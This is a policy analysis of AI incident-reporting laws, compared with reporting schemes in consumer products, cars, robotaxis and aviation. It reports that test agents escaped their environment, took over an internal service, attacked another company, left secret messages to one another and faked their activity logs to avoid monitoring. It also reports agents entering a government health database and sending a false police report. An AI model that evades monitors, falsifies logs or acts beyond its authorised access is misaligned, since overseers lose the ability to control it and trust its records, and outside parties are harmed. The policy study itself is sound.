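|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | Amended report, optional | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Discovery of the risk | Amended report, optional | Yes |
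| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination that it occurred | The new office may add requirements | No, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Infrastructure disruption, or a breach of law harming people in several countries | 2 days | Awareness | Full report after an incomplete first one | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death | 10 days | Awareness | As above | As above |
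| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Awareness | As above | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Infrastructure disruption; cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | 2; 5; 10; 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days | Yes, for signatories |
| EU, NIS2 directive | Significant cybersecurity incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Awareness | Final report a month after the fuller notice | Yes, through national laws |
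| China, 2025 rules | Cybersecurity incident in the upper three of four grades | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Discovery | Summary within 30 days of dealing with it | Yes |

A deadline that runs from discovery or awareness can be unclear, because people in a company learn things at different times. Some OpenAI staff saw agents on the internet in May, others investigated in early July, and nobody connected the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts. American product-safety rules are clearer, treating a company as having information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to grasp its significance. The company then has about ten working days to investigate, and 24 hours to report once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerous.

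If the clock starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred, the company can delay the deadline by continuing to deliberate. US securities law gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after they determine that it matters to investors, so the regulator, facing the same problem, also required them to make that determination without unreasonable delay. New York's 2025 bill instead addressed the problem by also starting the clock when a developer learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

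NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, balances speed and accuracy by requiring reports in stages. Within 24 hours, an organisation reports little more than that something has happened, whether it looks malicious and whether it could spread across borders. At 72 hours it adds a first assessment of severity, and a month later it explains the cause. China's rules set shorter deadlines, but they also let an organisation send the basic facts first if it doesn't yet know the rest. SB 53 requires a single report within 15 days, which is late for an emergency but early to expect a full explanation, though developers can amend the report later.

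### Four events under each law

The four events below show how far apart the tests are. The table treats Article 73 as if it already applied.

| Event | SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The July 2026 breach | No, according to California officials, though one kind is arguable | No | Probably, within 5 days | Incident |
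| An agent escapes its test environment and staff stop it inside the company | Only if it deceived the developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | No | Probably not | Hazard |
| A user's death linked to a chatbot | Probably not | Only if the chatbot is a high-risk system | Yes, within 10 days | Incident |
| Theft of model weights, with nobody hurt | No | No | Yes, within 5 days | Probably a hazard |

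Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". This is plainly right for three of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, which rules out both stolen weights and loss of control, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars.

The law's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, and only where the evaluation was designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and had not asked them to mislead OpenAI. KQED offered another explanation, that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation, but that overstates the exception.

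The breach was therefore arguably reportable. According to an outside review by the research organisation METR, reported by Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring. The remaining question would be whether the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents had joined an attack on another company without human direction, and the statute lists an autonomous cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe. However, the agents were looking for test answers, and the path from that to 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage is somewhat speculative. Officials were entitled to read the clause narrowly, but a cautious developer could have filed a report.

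The breach fits the European Code better, since a cyberattack involving the model is on the Code's list. The Act's exclusion for testing before release might still cover the research prototype that carried out most of the intrusion, but it is much harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

A death linked to a chatbot is the most familiar of the four events. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. SB 53 would probably not have required a report of such a death, because a developer has not obviously lost control of a chatbot that gives a vulnerable person dangerous replies, and one death is far from a catastrophe as the law defines it. Under the Code, a developer would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved, which it may learn only from a lawsuit.

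The Code and SB 53 differ most on stolen model weights. The Code requires an urgent report of the theft itself. Under SB 53, a developer whose best model was stolen by a criminal group might not have to report it to the state until somebody was hurt, and by then the thieves could have copied it many times.

None of the rules in the table clearly requires a company to report an escape that its staff stop inside the company. In July 2026, an escape of that kind happened a few days before the break-in.

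### Whether companies should have to report near misses

OpenAI's responders discovered the takeover of an internal service on 5 July, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. If the law had covered the takeover and set New York's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due on 8 July, two days before the break-in began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Even a 72-hour duty to report the break-in itself would have added little, because OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told the public the next day.

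A deadline for reporting near misses therefore has to be short if the reports are to prevent anything. A report on 8 July might still not have prevented anything, because OpenAI believed at the time that it had a software fault and would presumably have described one. The office receiving the report would have had two days to act, and would have had to notice something in it that OpenAI had missed.

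The better argument for covering near misses is that doing so serves the law's purpose. SB 53's findings say that reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help the government respond as dangerous capabilities appear. A test triggered mostly by deaths cannot do that. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. With so high a bar, a lack of reports could mean that nothing has happened or that nobody is reporting.

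State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill's text supports his view, since it would have made a critical failure of technical controls reportable if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach met that condition, but SB 53 leaves it much more room for dispute.

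The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower law. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the state does not intend the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. That limit is sensible, because an AI safety office does not need to know about a stolen laptop. Critics want the office to be told when a model itself breaks into a computer system, and few of them want every cybersecurity incident included.

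Newsom's spokesperson said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute's yearly review covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, so changing that definition takes a new bill.

OpenAI joined the calls for a stronger law on 21 August, a year after lobbying against SB 53. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wants the law to go beyond reporting. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious events, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and meet stricter security requirements.

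Darren Kimura, a technology chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, suspects mixed motives. Large companies can absorb the cost of such rules and smaller rivals may not be able to, so the request could protect OpenAI's lead. OpenAI says its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research, which gives this some weight. But a selfish motive would not make the rule a bad one, and the objection applies much more to the monitoring and security requirements than to reporting. Writing a short account of an escape costs little, and SB 53 binds only companies that can afford an enormous training run.

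### The cost of too many reports

A low reporting threshold can bring in more reports than the receiving body can handle. The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million medical device reports a year, many about malfunctions that hurt nobody. Since 2018 it has let manufacturers of many devices combine reports of certain malfunctions into quarterly summaries, but they must still report deaths and serious injuries individually.

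The number of AI reports would depend heavily on how the rule is worded. If a developer had to report every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction, it could file thousands of reports a week, most of them describing a blocked request. A rule limited to agents that enter someone else's systems would produce very few. Anthropic found three such incidents when it searched its test records. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the governor's office, cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A small team could read dozens of reports, though the number will grow as companies run more agents.

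A reporting duty that starts at discovery can also discourage discovery. Anthropic's search was voluntary, and a company that expected every finding to trigger a legal deadline might search less thoroughly. Requiring developers to search, as OpenAI proposes, would partly solve this. Another problem is that employees have to decide whether an event was serious enough to report. EU aviation law helps by listing reportable occurrences, such as a loss of separation between aircraft, so a pilot can check the list instead of estimating how close the event came to being fatal. Staff have 72 hours to report a listed occurrence.

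An AI threshold could borrow from both sectors. It could name a few events that developers must report within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt and whether or not the model is on sale:

- a model gains access to a system or network that its operators did not authorise
- model weights leave the developer's control
- a model disables or falsifies the monitoring that is supposed to watch it

The July breach and the internal takeover of 5 July would have qualified, as would a theft of model weights. Blocked attempts and minor failures could go into a periodic summary. In California, this could be part of the risk summaries that large developers already send the state. Deaths involving chatbots would need a separate rule that sets a severity threshold below catastrophe and requires the company running the chatbot to report.

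California is moving towards a broader test but had not changed the law by December 2026. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Their recommendations, published two months later, include expanded incident reporting. In *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions from the governor's office, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promises to work with the legislature on "full incident reporting" from January. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the reporting proposals are close to what Bullock would have recommended, but warns that a lot depends on the wording of the bill. SB 53 lost much of its reach while its wording was being settled.

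A new threshold may also take time to come into force. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and a faster start normally requires a two-thirds vote or a special procedure. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would bind developers from January 2028.

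## Making companies comply with a duty to report

A broader reporting threshold would require companies to report more events, but a company could still keep quiet about them. It usually knows about an incident before outsiders do, and reporting it can lead to lawsuits, bad press and a delayed product. Legislators mostly rely on fines to counter these incentives to stay silent.

### What a fine is worth

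A company that cares only about money will report an incident if p × F is greater than C, where p is the chance that the authorities discover an unreported incident, F is the fine and C is the cost of disclosure. With a 20% chance of detection and a fine capped at $1 million, the expected penalty for not reporting is at most $200,000. If disclosure would cost $500,000 in legal fees and lost business, the company will not report the incident.

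| Change | Chance of detection | Maximum fine | Expected penalty | Cost of disclosure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $1 million | $200,000 | $500,000 | Silence |
| Better detection | 60% | $1 million | $600,000 | $500,000 | Report |
| Higher cap | 20% | $3 million | $600,000 | $500,000 | Report |
| Cheaper disclosure | 20% | $1 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | Report |
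| Certain detection, expensive disclosure | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million | Silence |
| Fine of 3% of revenue, for a company earning $20 billion | 20% | $600 million | $120 million | $5 million | Report |

If disclosing an incident would cost a company $5 million, a $1 million fine is too small to make it report, even if it is certain to be caught. Delaying the release of a major model could easily cost $5 million.

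This calculation slightly understates the incentive to report, because a company that is caught usually bears the cost of disclosure anyway. The expected cost of silence is then p × (F + C), so reporting is cheaper whenever C is below pF / (1 − p). With the original numbers, that raises the break-even disclosure cost from $200,000 to $250,000. A company that is caught can also lose its customers or its operating licence. If that loss came to $50 million, reporting would be cheaper for any disclosure cost up to $12.75 million.

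### Late reports about consumer products

Section 15(b) of the US Consumer Product Safety Act imposes a broad duty to report. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if their information reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. The Commission advises companies to report if they are unsure whether they have to.

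The law also makes disclosure less risky for companies. A report is not an admission that the product is defective, and the Commission generally cannot publish it before a recall or settlement. Under the Commission's Fast Track programme, a company that starts a recall within 20 working days of reporting avoids a preliminary finding that its product is defective.

Even so, Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, waited more than two years to report a hazard. In December 2018 it began receiving reports that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people, pets and objects under the rear of the machine. By the time it told the Commission in March 2021, it had more than 150 such reports, including one of a child's death and 13 of injuries. The Commission warned the public in April over Peloton's objections, and Peloton recalled about 125,000 machines in May.

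In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million. About $16 million of this was for reporting late, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations, and the rest was for distributing recalled machines. Peloton had expected the recall to reduce its revenue by $165 million in a single quarter. On those figures, reporting would have cost more than the fine even if the fine had been certain. However, a recall in 2019 would have covered far fewer machines, so the delay probably cost Peloton money as well as hurting its customers.

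Prosecutors can also charge individuals, who may be deterred by the threat of prison even when their company would treat a fine as a business expense. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of Gree USA of failing to report that the company's dehumidifiers could catch fire, and in 2025 a judge sentenced both to more than three years in prison. Congress created this duty to report in 1972, but theirs was the first criminal prosecution of individuals under it, so few executives had probably worried about being prosecuted before.

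### Car defects and early-warning data

In the late 1990s the treads of some Firestone tyres began to peel off at speed, mostly on Ford Explorers, which then tended to roll over. In 1998 an analyst at the insurer State Farm told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, of 21 cases. Ford replaced tyres in Saudi Arabia and several other countries without telling NHTSA, because American law did not require it to. NHTSA opened an investigation only in May 2000, after a Houston television station reported on the crashes and drivers started to complain. Firestone recalled the tyres that August. NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths.

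Congress responded within months with the TREAD Act. It raised the maximum fine for a related series of violations from $925,000 to $15 million and required manufacturers to report safety campaigns abroad. It also made them send NHTSA regular "early-warning" reports with data on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. A manufacturer must send these reports whether or not it thinks its product has a defect, so it cannot delay them by continuing to investigate.

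The data did not prevent the next scandal, which involved ignition switches in some General Motors cars. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. By 2005, GM engineers knew this could happen, but the company closed an inquiry that year because no fix made an acceptable business case. GM did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

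NHTSA already had many of the clues. It had early-warning reports and complaints about airbags that failed to open, and its files included a 2007 report by a Wisconsin state trooper that linked the ignition switch to the airbags' failure in a fatal crash. An NHTSA official proposed an investigation that year, but a panel decided against it. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the staff who screened the data lacked training, and that NHTSA did little to check whether manufacturers' reports were complete and accurate.

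In 2014 NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum allowed, which was about as much as GM took in every two hours. The following year GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over hiding an ignition-switch defect from NHTSA and misleading buyers. Congress then raised the maximum civil fine to $105 million. A larger fine gives companies more reason to send data, but it would not have helped NHTSA recognise the pattern in the reports it already had.

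### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated driving is the closest precedent for AI. When companies began putting automated cars on public roads, NHTSA had few rules for them and little information about how they performed. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order requiring about a hundred companies to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises.

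Companies had to report a crash if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They did not have to decide whether the system had caused the crash, so they could not avoid reporting by disputing the cause. The original order required companies to report serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten days. They reported minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly. Companies that failed to report faced fines of about $23,000 a day, up to about $115 million.

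NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 version extended the one-day deadline to five days and set a minimum of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only consequence was a towed vehicle. Manufacturers had complained about the burden of reporting trivial events.

The reports are hard to use for comparing companies. In the first data NHTSA published on driver assistance, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes and Honda for 90. Tesla had many more cars using such systems, and its cars transmit crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. NHTSA did not know how many miles each company's systems had driven, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. Tesla also marked its crash descriptions as confidential, and NHTSA redacted them.

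AI incident reports will have the same problem. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find and report more incidents than one that barely looks. A regulator that ranks developers by number of reports would therefore discourage them from searching.

### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its reports left out the dragging.

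Cruise staff also met officials and played a video of the crash. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they relied on the video to show what had happened rather than explaining it, and a poor internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

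Cruise then paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing the permits cost Cruise much more. It halted its operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. GM also blamed competition and the cost of expanding, so the incomplete report was only one cause of GM's decision.

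California issues no permits for training or testing AI models, so it has no similar permit to suspend. Cruise's case also shows why a regulator has to check what reports contain as well as whether companies file them.

### Fines under the AI laws

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). The fines apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review). Smaller frontier developers therefore have a duty to report but can't be fined under SB 53 if they fail to. New York's cap will be $1 million for a first violation and higher for later ones.

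Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, this maximum is hundreds of times California's, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

In August, Bauer-Kahan questioned whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and outsiders still have little evidence to settle the question. The state's first annual summary of incidents under the law is not due until 2027, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). That summary will cover only reported incidents.

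### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. The complaint does not list SB 53 as a basis for the suit, but SB 53 could still come up because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

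Under the state's own reading of SB 53's threshold, a claim that OpenAI failed to report the breach would have been hard to win. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and Bonta makes a similar accusation. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. The state probably chose the older laws partly because they let a court order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines in such cases.

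OpenAI has acknowledged the breach and the earlier takeover of its internal systems. The rest of the case is largely allegations, on which no court has ruled. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it supervised them. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, its own responders found the first clues and then contacted Hugging Face.

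Bonta says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public doesn't know what counted as a loss of control, so the cases could range from break-ins to harmless page visits. SB 53's rule on loss of control did not require OpenAI to report any of them unless somebody was hurt.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The attorney general's office served a subpoena on 30 September. The office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

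*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged "constructively" with the attorney general. His complaint about who is being sued is fair, since other developers have disclosed similar break-ins, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI withheld records.

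The state is asking for fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if a court counted misleading statements about safety individually, as California courts did with misleading marketing materials in a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants. The penalties in that case came to $302 million.

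Four advocacy groups filed a separate suit that month against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to police in Philadelphia, among other incidents. Private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under this law, but if the case survives early challenges, the groups could demand internal records from all five developers.

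### Detecting silence

Better detection makes any fine more effective without a legislature having to raise the cap. Audits are the most direct way to detect violations. NHTSA opened one in August 2025 after noticing that Tesla had submitted some crash reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

An auditor can often catch a company that habitually fails to report incidents by reading a small random sample of its logs. Suppose 80 unreported incidents are scattered at random through a developer's logs, and the auditor can recognise any incident in the part they read. If they read 1% of the logs, their chance of finding at least one incident is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%. If they read 5%, it is about 98%. But if the company is hiding only one incident, the chances fall to 1% and 5%, so that incident is more likely to come out through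 a tip.

SB 53 does not require outside audits, although the vetoed SB 1047 would have required them every year. The review of the Hugging Face breach shows how limited a voluntary outside review can be. According to Mission Local, OpenAI restricted the reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to an 18-day period that began a month after staff first noticed something wrong. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the problem.

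California's legislature has since passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists the bill as "chaptered", meaning it has become law. If assessors checked a developer's logs against the reports it had filed, they would help enforce SB 53.

Staying silent is also riskier for a company when others can report the same incident. Hugging Face knew about the July breach before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the German wiki. Testing contractors and cloud providers may hold records of the same events. California's Office of Emergency Services already takes reports from the public, so it could look for incidents that outsiders have reported but developers have not. Regulators can also compare records with one another, as they did in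 Cruise's case. Employees may know about incidents that leave no trace outside the company, but they need legal protection to speak up.

A nil return is a statement that a company has nothing to report. NHTSA's order required one for any month in which a company had no new crashes or updates to submit. Without nil returns, a regulator that hears nothing cannot tell whether a company had no incidents, never looked for any or decided to hide them. Requiring one gives whoever signs it a reason to ask the engineers first. A company that hides an incident must also make a false statement, which is easier to prove than a failure to report. But an executive who has not looked for incidents can honestly sign that they know of none, so the statement should describe what the company searched.

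California could add nil returns (statements that there were no incidents to report) to the risk summaries that large developers already send to the Office of Emergency Services. But Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) says that a developer can set its own reasonable schedule for those summaries. A nil return would need a fixed date so that the office would know when one was missing.

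## Protecting people who report in confidence

An executive who signs a nil return, stating that there were no incidents to report, depends on engineers to admit anything that went wrong. Fining the company does little to make them do so, because an engineer who fears blame can often keep a mistake out of the records. American pilots had the same fear in the 1970s, when aviation officials began asking them to describe their own mistakes.

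### From TWA 514 to NASA

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in a storm. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountaintop. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. According to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Linda Connell, who later ran NASA's reporting system, says the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

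The FAA opened its own reporting programme in May 1975. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would not discipline any of the people involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, and reporters got anonymity only if they asked for it in writing.

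Pilots had reason to be wary. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes an earlier FAA scheme for reporting near-collisions, which ran from 1968 to 1971. Reports fell sharply after the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity, and the scheme closed. Connell says the 1975 programme received no reports in its first six months, but Eisenbraun cites a roughly tenfold rise once NASA took over, which implies that a few did arrive.

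The Air Line Pilots Association told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself, and suggested NASA, which had no power to punish pilots and already studied human error in aviation. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. NASA sent 130 bulletins about possible hazards, and the FAA and others replied to 108 of them.

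The waiver of discipline was much the same in 1976 as in 1975, so it cannot explain the difference. The likely causes are the change of recipient and the support of pilots' and controllers' organisations, which agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who criticised the industry's plan for an AI findings exchange, once clipped the corner of controlled airspace near a busy airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, Accascina wrote in CircleID, so "remain clear" sounded like permission to enter. A report of such a slip goes through five steps, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe:

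1. The pilot fills in a form and sends it to NASA. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They look for crimes, accidents and hazards that somebody must deal with at once.
3. An analyst may phone the pilot for more detail.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy.
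5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, add the report to a database if it merits further analysis, and destroy the original.

*The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, which Reynard wrote while directing the system, says the analysts are not allowed to check a pilot's report with anyone else. NASA therefore learns what the pilot believed happened, which may be wrong.

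The strip matters if the FAA hears about the violation from someone else, such as the controller. The FAA can still investigate and put a violation on record, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
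- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes are not confidential, and NASA passes them to investigators with the names attached. For all other reports, the FAA states that no reporter's confidentiality has ever been breached under NASA's management.

The system offers two kinds of immunity. "Use immunity" means that the FAA cannot use the report, or anything derived from it, against the people in it. "Transactional immunity" means that the reporter escapes a penalty even if the FAA has other evidence. Reynard considered use immunity essential but could imagine a successful system without transactional immunity.

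### The attempt to end the waiver

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing the waiver and keeping only the confidentiality. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," Bond said. The FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

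Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, reviewed the agency's cases and was less impressed. Eisenbraun reports that the FAA had lost its chance in about 28% of them because it did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. Burton blamed the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40%.

The two sides compromised in July 1979. The original waiver had covered everyone involved in an incident once somebody reported it. The new one covers only those who file, which gives each member of a crew a reason to send a separate report. It also added the conditions that filers must prove they filed and have no previous violation.

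The narrower waiver did not stop people from reporting, although pilots' groups had feared that losing immunity would. Reports rose from about 3,000 a year in the early days to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and reached 106,087 in 2023. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Some of the growth reflects increased air traffic and online forms, and airlines can now forward reports from their internal systems. Fear of punishment also explains only some of the reporting, since about 42% of reports have nothing to do with a violation, according to AOPA.

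### Letting the employer in

A pilot who reports only to NASA can keep the airline from learning about the problem, but then the airline cannot retrain anyone or correct a checklist. The Aviation Safety Action Program solves this by involving the employer. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a company manager, an employee representative (usually from a union) and an FAA inspector review each report together. They decide by consensus whether to accept it and what should follow, such as extra training. Consensus means that each member finds the outcome acceptable, even if it is not ideal. If they cannot agree on a report of an apparent violation, the inspector decides whether to accept it.

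The FAA takes no action against someone whose report the committee accepts, as long as that person completes the training. The airline may not discipline the person based on the report, but it may act on evidence it found independently. If a report reveals reckless or intentional behaviour, the FAA may use only basic facts from it, such as the date and flight number, to start its own investigation. If a report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification, both the FAA and the airline may use the whole report.

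Any of the three parties can leave at any time. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 after the company and the union disagreed over discipline. An AI developer that copied the committee would have trouble filling the employees' seat, because few AI engineers belong to a union.

### Europe's just-culture rules

EU Regulation 376/2014 legally requires pilots, controllers and mechanics to report listed occurrences, and protects them with a "just culture" rule. They are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but they can still be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations.

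Under the European rules, a government may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only through a report. This protection is narrower than the American waiver, which still applies when the regulator has other evidence. But the European rules also bind employers, who may not penalise staff on the basis of a report and must consult staff representatives before adopting internal just-culture rules. Each country names a body to hear employees' complaints. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

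The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, and a prosecutor may see an honest mistake differently from a safety regulator. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an air traffic controller over a 2013 near-collision in which nobody was hurt. Switzerland applies the regulation although it is outside the EU. The near-collision happened before the regulation existed, but the regulation might not have stopped the prosecution even if it had applied.

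### The hospital privilege

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects a hospital's analysis of an error if the hospital sends it to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that collects such material from many hospitals. The analysis then becomes "patient safety work product". Patients who sue generally cannot obtain it, and neither can most regulators, with a narrow exception for evidence of a crime. The protection does not cover the patient's medical record or other original records.

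The hard cases involve documents with two purposes. Many states require hospitals to write incident reports, and some hospitals put these in the protected system and refused to hand them over in lawsuits. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the privilege did not cover a report that state law required, and the federal health department issued similar guidance in 2016. In Florida, voters added a right to see records of adverse medical incidents to the state constitution in 2004. The state's Supreme Court rejected a hospital's argument that the federal privilege overrode this right in 2017, siding with the family of Marie Charles, who had suffered a severe neurological injury in hospital.

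Hospitals therefore have to decide which file a document belongs in before they know whether anyone will sue. Participation is also voluntary, and many hospitals already had other safety programmes. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals found this valuable, but some were still unsure what the law protected.

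| Scheme | What it protects | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity, and the reporter from penalties for an inadvertent violation | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, lack of competence |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | The reporter from FAA action, and from discipline based on the report | Reckless or intentional conduct, crime, drugs, alcohol, falsification |
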